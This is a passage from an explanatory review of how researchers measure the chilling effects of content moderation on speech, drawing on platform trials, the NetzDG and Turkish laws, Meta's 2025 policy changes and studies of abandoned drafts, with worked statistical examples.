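In the trial that began in August 2022, Nextdoor hid a comment only after another user had reported it and a model had predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Many people had already seen the comments by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. In the trial that began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments almost as soon as people wrote them, and kept those with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more out of the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Neither trial detected a change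 in how often people visited or how much they posted.

The 2023 trial was a less drastic change than the 95% figure suggests. In the control group, only about 1 in 1,700 of the posts people viewed were offensive, as were about 1 in 400 of the comments. Hiding nearly all the offensive posts made little difference to what an average user saw, so it is not surprising that such users behaved as before.

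Most people on Nextdoor also post so rarely that a fairly large change would be hard to detect. The trials could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. In the 2022 trial, users wrote an average of about 0.7 comments each, with a standard deviation of about 5.3, so that limit was about 0.11 comments, or 15%. The same calculation for the 2023 trial gives nearly 40%. The measured changes in commenting were close to zero, which counts against a very large effect, but a 10% fall in comments could have gone undetected.

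The biggest limitation for studying chilling effects is that Nextdoor randomised readers, not authors. If Ann writes an offensive post, Nextdoor hides it from readers in the test group and shows it to readers in the control group, whichever group Ann is in, and never tells her. The trials can show how people react to seeing less offensive content, but not what Ann would do if she learned that a filter had hidden her post. The paper lists filters that inform the author among the designs researchers have yet to test.

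The 2022 trial included a weak test of whether people comment less when they know about a filter. Users in the test group had a button that switched between "Filter Comments" and "All Comments", which could have alerted them that Nextdoor might filter their own comments too. They commented as much as the control group, but they used the button less than 1% of the times it appeared, so most of them may never have noticed it.

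Evidence is mixed on how readers react to seeing fewer offensive posts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less of it spent less time on the sites and viewed fewer adverts. This could matter for studies of moderation, because people who spend less time on a site usually post less there, even if they aren't afraid to post.

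### Randomising what happens to authors

Researchers can randomise the treatment of authors without controlling the platform. In an experiment for *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported a random selection of hateful posts to Twitter for breaking its rules, which made Twitter more likely to remove them. The reports had no detectable effect on the authors' activity or their likelihood of posting hate again, but the people the posts attacked became more active.

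This result need not conflict with the fall in posting on Facebook, because a report only raises the chance of a removal. If reporting raised that chance by 5 percentage points and each removal led to 4 fewer posts, reported users would write only 0.2 fewer posts on average (0.05 × 4), which would be easy to miss. A useful comparison with Facebook would need the estimated effect per removal and its margin of error, not just the absence of a significant difference.

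Platforms can run much larger trials of this kind. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports trials that randomised the length of suspensions on Roblox, a gaming platform where users can also chat. In July and August 2024, 511,304 users with a first violation in the past month were suspended for either one hour or one day. The longer suspension reduced the share who broke a rule again by 6.7%, with no significant change in the time people spent on Roblox. A separate trial compared one-day and three-day suspensions among 262,745 users with a second violation. The longer suspension reduced the share who reoffended by 8.1%, again with no significant change in time spent.

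The effects differed between new and frequent offenders. Among first-time offenders on Roblox, a one-day suspension reduced reoffending by 12.6% compared with a one-hour suspension, but also reduced time spent on the platform by 5.1%. Frequent offenders spent about as much time on Roblox either way. The suspension itself could explain most or all of the 5.1% drop, even if some people switched to another account. Gleason and colleagues started counting when the suspension began, and the extra 23 hours take up about 4% of the 26-day trial, or more for anyone suspended after the first day. The drop is therefore weak evidence for the worrying possibility that a harsher penalty mainly drives away people who rarely cause trouble.

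Time spent is also a poor measure of speech, because someone can play for hours without typing anything. Roblox's experiments with chat moderation come closer to measuring it. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (Roblox, 2026) reports that notices about rule-breaking messages, together with time-outs, led to 5% fewer filtered messages in 2025. Roblox treats this as an improvement in behaviour, but gives no figure for the total number of messages. Suppose users normally send 1,000 messages and the filter blocks 20. The number blocked would fall to 19 if users reworded one rude message, but also if they sent 5% fewer messages of every kind, including 49 fewer that would have passed the filter.

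### Caution that both groups share

None of the trials described so far measures the caution people feel simply because they know a platform moderates. Suppose users would write 10 posts a week without a filter, 8 if they know about one, and 7 after also receiving a removal notice. A trial that sends notices to a random half of moderated users would compare 7 with 8 and find an effect of 1 post. The full effect on those who received notices is 3 posts, but the trial misses 2 of them because the control group also knows about the filter and already writes 2 fewer.

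A bigger sample doesn't help, because a trial with 10 million users would estimate the 1-post difference very precisely but still leave out the other 2. Exempting the control group from the filter would also change little at first, because people who don't know they are exempt will stay as careful as before. If the platform told them, the trial would test the announcement as well as the exemption, and the news might spread to users who are not exempt.

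Randomising individuals gives researchers thousands of independent cases, and it works well when one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. *Filtering Offensive Content* uses this design for readers, and *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) uses it for prompts that appear before people post. It is less safe to assume this independence for penalties, because people talk to their friends. Gleason and colleagues found no strong evidence that a one-day suspension deterred people less when more of their friends had been suspended for only an hour (p = 0.152). But the test measured reoffending by suspended users, so it could not detect whether friends who had never been suspended became quieter.

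Threshold comparisons share this limitation and also apply to fewer cases. Their estimates describe borderline comments and may not apply to a harmless comment that scores 0.2 but is removed because a user wrongly reported it. Its author could be more shocked, and stop commenting for longer, than someone who knew their comment might be removed.

### Randomising notices

Researchers can measure part of this shared caution by randomising what people learn about moderation. *Short of Suspension* (Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) studied onlookers. The researchers predicted which Twitter accounts were likely to be suspended and saved lists of their followers. When Twitter suspended an account, the researchers sent warnings to a random selection of its followers who had also used hateful language. The warnings temporarily reduced hateful language, so news of someone else's punishment can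 change behaviour.

However, that outcome is deterrence, and *Short of Suspension* studied only people who had already used hateful language. To look for a chilling effect, researchers could send similar warnings to followers with no history of hateful posts and count all their later posts. The comparison would still understate the effect of the suspension itself, because followers who received no warning might have noticed that the account was gone.

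A month-long trial in 2016 randomised whole discussions in Reddit's r/science community. Some of the 2,190 discussions opened with a notice that moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups* quotes the notice, which also mentioned the community's 1,200 moderators. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* gives a 70% increase in participation by new users, although such a warning might be expected to deter them. Their comments were also more likely to follow the rules.

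The r/science result is good evidence that announcing strict moderation need not silence newcomers. But moderators removed comments in every discussion, so the trial measured the effect of the announcement, not the removals. The notice may have encouraged people by promising protection from abuse or by telling them what they could safely post. A vague warning from a platform with a secret filter would do neither. *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture*, by Kim, McDonald and colleagues, describes a randomised trial in which Nextdoor announced its guidelines to people joining new groups, but that study looked mainly at civility, not at how much people held back.

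### Randomising whole communities

When researchers assign whole communities to different rules, people who hear about a removal are in the same treatment group as the person whose content was removed. *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with 520 Americans in six private Reddit communities. Members discussed politics for four weeks in 2024. Two communities had moderation, with reminders to stay civil and Reddit's spam filter and community controls. In another two, the researchers paid members for commenting, and the last two had neither moderation nor payment.

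Moderation had no detectable effect on toxicity or on how unevenly members participated. Unevenness would not change if every member wrote half as many comments, so this measure can miss a drop in the amount of speech. The trial also had little toxicity to reduce, and moderators mostly stated the civility rules without enforcing them. It therefore provides little evidence about a filter that regularly deletes people's comments.

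With only two communities in each condition, even a fairly large effect could be indistinguishable from ordinary differences between communities. For example, suppose that comments per member vary between similar communities with a standard deviation of 30% of the average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% fall, a trial would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30/10)² ≈ 141

communities in each condition. Adding members to the existing communities would not solve the problem, because the differences between communities would remain. Oswald and colleagues recommend using more communities, although they note that only social media companies have the resources to do this at scale.

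A more informative trial would vary the share of moderated users who receive a notice between communities. Suppose moderated users write 10 posts a month in communities with no notices. In communities where half of them receive a notice, recipients write 8.5 posts and the others write 9.2. Comparing the two groups within the same community gives an effect of 0.7 posts. Comparing each group with the communities without notices shows that notices reduce posting by 1.5 posts among recipients and by 0.8 among the others. In the EU, where platforms must give users a statement of reasons, a trial would probably have to vary the wording or timing of notices instead of withholding them.

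Even this design can't remove caution that people have learned elsewhere on the platform. If a user has seen posts disappear from ten other communities, switching off the filter in the eleventh may change nothing for months. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) raises a similar problem with trials that ask people to quit social media for a few weeks. Such a short break may not undo the effects of years of use, so the trials don't measure what would have happened if people had never joined. For moderation, a closer test would assign people to communities with different filters when they first join a platform and follow them for years, though many would still bring habits from other platforms.

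## What happens to speech when a law or platform rule changes?

A new law or platform rule can make everyone more or less cautious, including people who have never had a post removed. Studying such a change can therefore reveal some of the shared caution that a randomised trial misses. Comparison groups are hard to find because a law usually applies to a whole country at once. Researchers compare people the law threatens with people who have little to fear from it, or with people in a neighbouring country.

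Suppose critics of a new law wrote 100 posts a month before it took effect and 80 afterwards, while a comparison group went from 100 to 97. A difference-in-differences study subtracts one change from the other:

(80 − 100) − (97 − 100) = −17.

The comparison group's drop of 3 posts represents the effect of everything else that changed that month, such as the start of the holidays. Subtracting it from the critics' drop of 20 leaves 17 posts, which is the study's estimate of the law's effect.

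This estimate is correct only if the critics would also have written 3 fewer posts without the law, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the law, but they can check whether the two groups followed similar trends before it. Suppose the critics had gone from 110 posts to 100 in the previous month while the comparison group stayed at 100. If that decline of 10 posts a month had continued, only 7 of the 17 posts would be attributable to the law. Researchers can also run the analysis as if the law had begun a year earlier and look for an effect on that false date. Neither check helps if something else happens to only one of the groups just as the law takes effect.

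### Turkey's 2020 law

In July 2020, Turkey extended its internet law to social media platforms for the first time, according to *Social Network Providers, Representatives and the Legal Framework* by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association. Platforms with more than a million daily visits from Turkey must appoint a local representative who answers to the authorities, and must obey official removal orders, often within 48 hours, according to ITIF's *Turkey’s Content Moderation Regulation* (2025). The law also required platforms to give the government user data on request.

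In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent* (2026), Magesan, Morales and Muço followed over 700 Twitter users who wrote 7 million posts. They compared dissenters, who had publicly criticised the law when it was announced, with groups the law was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. After the law came into force, dissenters and political exiles posted 15% to 20% fewer tweets and engagement with their posts fell sharply, but the effect later faded.

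Celebrities are an imperfect comparison group because they often tweet for different reasons than dissenters do. A singer may post more when concerts resume after a lockdown, while a political activist may post more during a scandal. The two groups' posting rates could follow the same trend for a year and then diverge because of the news. Celebrities may also have become more careful, in which case the comparison would understate the effect on dissenters.

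Dissenters who were identified by their criticism of the law when it was announced may also have been unusually active at the time. Their posting would then have fallen afterwards even without fear, as it does for users whose busy spell ends after a removal. Supporters of the law who were arguing about it in the same weeks would be a useful extra comparison group. However, fear that wore off would better explain why posting recovered, because after a busy spell it would fall to its usual level and stay there.

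Platforms did little to comply with the law, so Magesan and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to the enforcement they expected. This fits Schauer's theory, in which speakers respond to the expected penalty. Dissenters would have been cautious while they thought Twitter might identify them to the government, and bolder once they saw that this rarely happened.

Even when platforms' compliance is limited, prosecutors can still read public tweets and charge critics who use their real names. If prosecutions rose in the same months, some of the fall could be a reaction to actual punishment. Comparing anonymous dissenters with named ones would help separate that reaction from the law's own effect, because a law that lets the government request user data mainly increases the risk for people it can't already identify.

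The drop in engagement suggests that readers may have become cautious too. Dissenters whose followers stop replying and retweeting have less reason to post, even if they aren't afraid themselves. Part of the 15% to 20% could therefore be due to the readers' caution.

The people in the study averaged roughly 10,000 posts each, so they were far more committed to speaking than most users. Someone who tweets about politics twice a year might give up more easily and never return. The chilling effect may also fade only when a law goes unenforced. An automated filter enforces its rules every day, so its users have less reason to relax.

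### Germany's fines for hateful posts

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) gave large platforms 24 hours to remove clearly illegal posts after a user reported them, and seven days for less obvious cases. Companies that systematically failed to do so risked fines of up to €50 million. The law took effect in October 2017, and the fines applied from January 2018. It did not require platforms to search for illegal posts with software, so it is better evidence about stricter moderation in general than about automated filters.

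Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, compared about 600 German followers of the right-wing populist party AfD with about 740 followers of Austria's Freedom Party who lived outside Germany, mostly in Austria. Their main sample was about 160,000 tweets on migration and religion from July 2016 to June 2019. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected German tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the word for "refugee" and compared users who were more exposed to the law with other users. Both teams measured toxicity with Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a text rude or disrespectful.

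| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andres and Slivko | AfD followers in Germany | Freedom Party followers outside Germany | −5% |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | AfD followers | Other users | −5% |
| Jiménez Durán and colleagues | The quarter of users who were most toxic before the law | Other users | −19% |

The 19% figure is probably too high because of how the study chose its most toxic users. The toxicity of individual tweets had a standard deviation of about 0.22, so luck alone would typically move the average of someone with 20 tweets by 0.22/√20 ≈ 0.05. Suppose all users were equally toxic in the long run, with an average score of 0.40. The quarter with the highest scores before the law would average about 0.46 by luck, then fall back to 0.40, while the others would rise from 0.38 to 0.40. A difference-in-differences study would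 then find an effect of about −0.08, close to the reported −0.073, even if the law did nothing.

Checking earlier trends would not reveal this problem. The researchers ranked users by their average over the whole period before the law, so the most toxic group's scores could look steady throughout that period and then drop as soon as it ended. Part of the 19% is probably real, because users differ in how toxic they are and those who tweet more have steadier averages. The estimates for AfD followers are more believable, since following a party doesn't depend on whether a user's tweets happened to be unusually toxic or mild during that period.

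Andres and Slivko found that the German and Austrian groups followed similar trends before the law, and they found no effect when they pretended the law began in January 2017. The weakness of their comparison is that the Freedom Party joined the Austrian government in December 2017, two weeks before the German fines began, which could have changed how its followers wrote about migration.

The average score for tweets attacking people for their identity fell from 59.9 to 57.4 out of 100 in Germany but rose from 52.8 to 58.6 in Austria, so more of the gap between the two changes came from Austria than from Germany. The average score for severe toxicity fell from 33.4 to 28.7 in Germany and hardly changed in Austria. After adjusting for differences between users and other factors, the study estimates that the law reduced both scores by 2 to 3 points.

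### Removed, deterred or chilled?

Tweets could have become less hateful because Twitter removed the worst ones, or because people stopped writing illegal tweets or toned down lawful ones. Both teams could collect only tweets that were still online. Jiménez Durán and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the effects of removal and deterrence, and add that people may have had fewer hateful tweets to reply to.

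Andres and Slivko attribute most of the change to self-censorship. They point out that Twitter's reported removals under the law did not grow during 2018, although hate speech had already fallen by then. But Twitter published these figures only because the law required it, so they provide no baseline from before 2018. Removals might have jumped in January 2018 and then stayed level. The figures also leave out tweets Twitter removed under its own rules.

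The researchers' better argument is based on the median and maximum toxicity of each user's tweets in each month. If someone writes two tweets in a month, with toxicity scores of 40 and 80, removing the worse one lowers the maximum by 40 points but the median by only 20. The researchers estimate that after the law, the medians were 2.2 points lower than they would otherwise have been, and the maximums 2.0 points lower. That looks more like people softening their language than like Twitter removing the worst tweets. But the estimate for the maximum is imprecise, and its margin of error includes a fall nearly twice as large as the median's.

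If people were softening their ordinary tweets, much of what they changed was probably lawful. Perspective gives "I don't like refugees" a score of 0.41 and "refugees are trash" a score of 0.80. The average tweet in the German-Austrian study scored 0.43, close to the milder sentence, which no court would punish. The evidence that removal wasn't the main cause of the change therefore also suggests that the law changed lawful speech.

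Whether that was a chilling effect depends on why people changed their language. They may have feared deletion or prosecution, or they may have concluded from the law that other people found such language unacceptable. Penney's broader theory would count both as chilling effects, but Schauer's would count only the fear. People may also have changed their language without changing their opinions. Jiménez Durán and colleagues illustrate a change of about 0.07 with two tweets demanding that refugees leave Germany, only one of which calls them scum. The estimated effect on AfD followers was about a quarter of that.

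There is less evidence that the law reduced how often people tweeted. Andres and Slivko found no significant change in how often users tweeted about migration and religion, but their estimate of 0.4 fewer tweets a month has a 95% interval of roughly 5.7 fewer to 4.9 more. The average was 13.3 a month, so the law could have cut this tweeting by as much as 43% or raised it by as much as 37%, and the study would have missed a fall as large as the one in Turkey.

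Jiménez Durán and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. The most toxic users and AfD followers both wrote more tweets about refugees that stayed online after the law than before, relative to other users. Removals could only have lowered this count, so fear probably did not make these groups avoid the subject. They also estimate that the law increased the number of people visiting the regulated platforms by 8%, relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia and to the same sites in other countries. But visitors may never post, and the traffic data cover only nine months before the law.

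In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) accept that removing posts may distort online speech and suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead. Such rewriting would make chilling effects harder to measure, because researchers could no longer tell whether the author or the software had chosen milder wording.

### Counting deleted comments

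Critics of NetzDG feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines. *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* (Mchangama, 2024) describes an audit of deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries. Between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments were legal, depending on the country and platform. The highest figures were for Germany, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. Mchangama runs The Future of Free Speech, the institute that carried out the audit.

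A legal comment can still break a platform's rules against things like spam and harassment, so the audit doesn't show that 99.7% of the German deletions on Facebook were wrong. Some of the figures are still worrying, since more than 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion, such as support for a controversial candidate.

The audit couldn't determine who had deleted the comments. It could have been the platform's software, the person who ran the page, or the commenter. A newspaper that deletes insults from its own Facebook page may be doing so for reasons unrelated to the law, whereas someone who deletes their own comment out of fear is censoring themselves. Mchangama notes that Meta finds nearly 95% of the hate speech it acts on before anyone reports it, but this figure doesn't show how many of the audited comments Meta deleted.

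The share of deleted comments that are legal can rise because people post fewer illegal comments, so a high share does not prove that platforms became more cautious. Suppose that platforms delete 900 legal comments and 100 illegal ones a month, so 90% of deleted comments are legal. If a new law deters people from writing 90 of the illegal comments, the legal share will rise to about 99%, even though platforms treat legal comments exactly as before. To find out whether the law caused more deletions of legal comments, researchers would need to know how many legal comments people posted and how many of those platforms deleted, both before and after the law.

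According to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*, the German government's 2020 evaluation of the law similarly found too little data to judge platforms' decisions. An earlier study, *Germany's NetzDG*, found that the law had not led to mass requests for takedowns. That is some evidence against the worst predictions, but people can also hold back from posting without anyone requesting a takedown.

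Self-censorship can reduce the number of deletions. Lantern, which makes software for avoiding internet censorship, summarises a 2017 study of tweets censored by the Turkish government. The researchers found 513,719 censored tweets in a sample from the 2015 general election, but only 142,492 in a larger sample from the months after the failed coup of July 2016. They attributed 43% of the decline to people using Twitter less and the rest to self-censorship. Someone who counted only censored tweets would have wrongly concluded that censorship had eased by 72%.

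That split is rough, because it attributes to self-censorship all of the decline that lower usage can't explain. Some of the decline could have come from the difference between an election and a coup as subjects, or from the government sending fewer requests. But this is a real case in which a fall in censorship probably didn't mean that people felt freer to speak.

### When X hid people's likes

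Researchers can also test for a chilling effect by removing its suspected cause. If people avoid an activity because others can see it, they should do more of it when their names are hidden. A decrease in posts after a stricter law such as NetzDG could come from deletions as well as self-censorship. Hiding names doesn't delete anything, so an increase would be much easier to interpret.

On 12 June 2024, X stopped showing users which posts other people had liked. A post's author could still see who liked it. *Hiding Liker Identity Did Not Increase Engagement With Reputationally Risky Content* examines 153,704 posts by 1,045 accounts, from eight weeks before the change to four weeks after it. Some of the accounts belonged to people whose posts could be embarrassing to like: politicians, political influencers, people a campaign group lists as extremists, and sex workers who use OnlyFans. The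 comparison accounts belonged to actors, singers, gamers and technology influencers.

Likes for the risky accounts rose by an estimated 1% relative to the others, with a 95% interval from −2.3% to 4.4%. This rules out a large effect on total likes. The paper set 1% as the smallest change that would matter and calls the result a true null, but the interval extends well beyond 1%, so a small increase remains possible.

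A second comparison used reposts of the same risky posts. Reposts remained public, so this comparison helps to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the news. Left-leaning political influencers received 12.6% more likes relative to the comparison accounts, but their likes did not rise significantly relative to their reposts. This suggests that people were probably more interested in their posts that month, rather than freer to like them. Across all the risky accounts, likes fell by 1% relative to reposts, with an interval from −2.5% to 0.5%.

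The comparison with reposts also has weaknesses. In two of the weeks before the change, likes already differed from their expected level relative to reposts by more than 4%, although the difference did not form a steady trend. X may also show posts with more likes to more people, some of whom will repost them. Extra likes would then raise reposts too, and the comparison would miss part of the effect.

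The researchers also asked 203 American users of X how likely they were to like posts on various topics, on a scale from 0 to 100. For controversial topics such as abortion and gun control, answers were about 3 to 5 points higher when participants imagined their likes were private. But each participant answered for both public and private likes, which may have suggested to them that privacy should make a difference. Answers also rose by 3.7 points for pop culture, an uncontroversial topic.

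Fear of being seen may have had an effect even though the study found no increase. About 47% of participants first learned of the change from the survey, so they couldn't have reacted to it before then. The results were similar four months after the change, but many users may still not have known about it. Some may have worried that a post's author or X itself could see their likes, and others may already have been using anonymous accounts for anything embarrassing. A small number of very active accounts also produce many of the likes, so a change among ordinary users could be hard to detect in the total.

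Studying the removal of a filter would raise similar problems, because users might stay careful out of habit. An increase in posting would be good evidence that the filter had held people back, but the lack of an increase would be weaker evidence that it hadn't.

### Meta changes several things at once

Meta's January 2025 changes are the closest thing to a large-scale experiment in removing an automated filter. Meta adjusted its software to focus on serious violations, such as those involving drugs and terrorism, and to act on milder ones only after a user reported them, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. At the same time, it announced it would replace its fact-checkers with notes written by volunteers, and it started showing people more political content.

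Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) found that the company deleted a statement that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and allowed users to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. An increase in such remarks could therefore mean that users were reacting to the new rules, that the moderation software was removing less, or both.

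These changes could lead some people to speak more and others to speak less. Meta called its announcement "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes", which implies that the old filter had been suppressing harmless posts. But according to ASIS International (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2019 that rules against intimidation protect speech by keeping people from being frightened into silence. A total count of posts would show only the net result of these two effects.

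The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected nearly 8 million comments on American lawmakers' Facebook posts from the six months before and after the changes. It used an AI system to find comments that probably broke Meta's current rules. WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* gives the number in each category, and Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the total number of comments. The shares in the table are the number in each category divided by that total.

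| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Hate speech | 6,900 | 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 100% | 100% |

The number of threats and hateful comments roughly quadrupled, but their share of all comments rose by only about 70%. The share that involved bullying or harassment didn't change. The 70% increase doesn't show that people wrote more threats, because Meta's software may have removed fewer of them. Meta told WIRED that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms did not increase in 2025.

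The change in filtering is unlikely to explain all of the 3.4 million extra comments, nearly all of which apparently broke no rule. If it did, the old filter would have been suppressing more than half of the permitted comments on lawmakers' posts. A new president had also taken office, and Meta had started recommending political posts, so many more people probably saw them. If 2.5 times as many people saw the posts and the same proportion commented, the number of comments would rise by about this much even if no one had become more willing to comment.

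Some people may have stopped commenting even though the total number of comments grew. According to 404 Media, the campaign groups' survey covered Meta users in groups that Meta's hate speech rules are supposed to protect, and many of them described more self-censorship after the changes. If 1,000 of these people stopped commenting and 10,000 others started, the total could still grow.

A better study would look at non-political posts, such as those in gardening or football groups. The change in filtering affected these groups too, but the promotion of political content should have affected them much less. Researchers would again need to count attempted posts and divide them by the number of people who saw each discussion. They could then compare people who had lost a post under the old filter with similar people who had not. Only Meta has the data for this.

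### Laws without an unaffected neighbour

Newer laws are harder to study this way than NetzDG. Andres and Slivko could compare Germans with Austrians because NetzDG applied only in Germany, but the EU's Digital Services Act covers both countries. A comparison with Switzerland or the United States would need stronger assumptions, and it would miss any change a platform made worldwide to keep its systems simple.

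The UK's Online Safety Act took effect in stages, with duties on illegal content starting in March 2025 and duties to protect children starting in July 2025. Some users may already have become more careful during the years of debate beforehand. A study that compared speech before and after July would count any caution that began in March as normal behaviour.

Access to data has also worsened in some respects. Jiménez Durán and colleagues searched the full archive of Twitter (now X) through its free research service, but the company closed that service in 2023 and now charges for access. They couldn't repeat their analysis on Facebook, which was far more popular in Germany, because Facebook didn't let researchers collect posts from users' profiles. Even full access to public posts would leave out whatever the platform had already removed. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers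 request data from the largest platforms. For studying a rule change, the most useful data would be daily counts of attempted posts, removals and views by topic, starting well before the change.

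## Can abandoned drafts and altered wording be detected?

A platform's count of attempted posts starts only when someone presses the publish button, so it misses remarks that people deleted and blunt words that they replaced before then. Platforms can detect some of these changes because people type into the platforms' own text boxes. Outsiders have to rely on the wording of published posts and whatever they can find on other sites.

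### Text that people type but don't post

Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, counted the posts and comments that people started but never shared. Kramer worked for Facebook and Das was an intern there, so they could add code to the boxes where users write. They treated a draft as abandoned if it had at least five characters and the user did not share it within ten minutes. They studied 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012.

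| | Users who abandoned at least one | Average number among those users | Share of all drafts abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 51% | 4.52 | 33% |
| Comments | 44% | 3.20 | 13% |

Over two and a half weeks, 71% of users abandoned at least one post or comment. The average across the whole sample was about 3.7 abandoned drafts per person.

People seem to have been thinking about their audience when they abandoned posts. They abandoned 34% of status updates, which any of their friends might read, but only 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. Users whose friends fell into many separate circles also abandoned more posts, perhaps because a remark had to suit relatives, colleagues and old schoolmates at once. Posts to groups were an exception, because people abandoned 38% of them even though the audience was well defined. Das and Kramer suggest that users doubted whether these posts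 were relevant enough. Users with more politically diverse friends abandoned slightly fewer posts, though one would expect them to abandon more if people mainly feared disagreement.

These are correlations, and their sizes are hard to interpret. According to the paper, a 1% increase in a user's age is associated with 15% fewer abandoned posts. That would mean a 34-year-old abandons about 80% fewer posts than a 31-year-old, so the figure presumably refers to a larger age difference.

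The ten-minute rule also produces both false positives and false negatives. It counts people as self-censoring if they left to answer the door or posted the same text after eleven minutes. It misses people who typed an angry comment, deleted it and immediately posted a polite one, although they altered their speech. Das and Kramer think their rates are probably too high because the measure is so imprecise.

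### Why did they stop?

An abandoned draft doesn't show why the user gave it up, so Das and Kramer turned to *The post that wasn't* (Sleeper, Balebako and colleagues, 2013), a diary study in which 18 Facebook users noted what they had thought of posting and why they had not. Their reasons fell into five groups: they did not want to start or continue an argument, offend anyone, bore anyone or present themselves in the wrong way, or they found posting too inconvenient. Fear that Facebook would remove the post was not among them. Eighteen people are too few to show that no Facebook users had this fear, and software had a smaller role in moderation then. But the study is a good reason not to treat the 33% as a chilling effect of moderation.

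Knowing what a draft said would help only a little in explaining why someone abandoned it. Hu and Barradas's small 2023 survey, *A Glance at Social Media Self-Censorship in North America*, asked people to imagine holding two controversial views and choose which they would be more willing to post. In the 43 usable responses, people were generally most reluctant to post openly discriminatory statements and more willing to post political ones. A filter is also more likely to remove discriminatory statements. Someone who deletes such a draft may fear the filter, their employer or their friends, and the text would look the same in each case.

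Even without knowing why users abandon drafts, researchers could compare drafts before and after a rule change, or between randomly chosen groups. However, the share of drafts that users abandon can be misleading. Suppose users start 100 posts a week and abandon 33, leaving 67. After the platform introduces a stricter filter, they learn to avoid risky subjects, so they start only 80 posts and abandon 24, leaving 56. The abandonment rate falls from 33% to 30% even though the number of published posts falls by 16%, because the rate excludes the 20 posts that users no longer start typing. Das and Kramer acknowledge this limit and describe their subject as "last-minute" self-censorship.

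### Asking Twitter users to reconsider

A randomised trial can detect some of the drafts that people never start. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports one that Twitter ran for six weeks in early 2021. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time. When a user tried to send a reply that a classifier scored as offensive, Twitter displayed the text and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. Half of the 219,052 users received these prompts, at most twice a day, and the other half never did.

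People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. The cancellation rate was 11% the first time someone saw a prompt and fell with each further prompt.

Many of the edits changed little. The researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals and found that 37 were less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 23 cases the user had made no real change, and in 18 they had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Outside annotators separately judged 34% of a larger sample of edited replies to be inoffensive.

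Users who could receive prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The published figures allow a rough estimate of where this reduction came from.

| Change among users who could receive prompts | Offensive replies per user |
|---|---|
| They wrote fewer replies that qualified for a prompt | −0.12 |
| They cancelled a reply after a prompt | −0.17 |
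| They edited a reply until it was no longer offensive | −0.14 |
| Total | −0.43 |

The total is close to the measured fall of 0.40 and implies that more than a quarter of the reduction came from replies that people never tried to send. These would not appear in a record of cancelled drafts, but the trial could detect them because the control group showed how many such replies people would otherwise have written.

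The prompts don't seem to have made people quieter in general. Users in the treatment group sent 1.3% more replies of all kinds, with a 95% interval from about −1% to +4%, which is good evidence against a large chilling effect on ordinary conversation. The replies people cancelled amounted to only 0.17 out of about 200 per user, too few to noticeably affect the total, so this result can't show whether people replaced them.

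A prompt is also milder than a removal because it carries no penalty and lets the user send the reply anyway, so people who cancelled may have just calmed down. Katsaros and colleagues did not study motives. The classifier looked for rude and abusive language, much of which was presumably lawful and some of which Twitter's rules may have allowed. The fall in offensive replies could therefore reflect deterrence, people changing their minds and some chilled speech.

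The most useful cases for measuring a chilling effect would be prompts that Twitter sent by mistake. In a test two months before the trial, annotators judged that 5% of the replies that qualified for a prompt were inoffensive. If the same was true during the trial, Twitter sent prompts for about 10,600 inoffensive replies. If users cancelled 9% of those too, they dropped roughly 960. The real number could be much lower, because people may be quicker to ignore a prompt that is plainly wrong. Twitter could have checked by having annotators read the cancelled drafts, but that would have meant showing strangers text that users had decided not to publish.

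### The privacy cost of reading drafts

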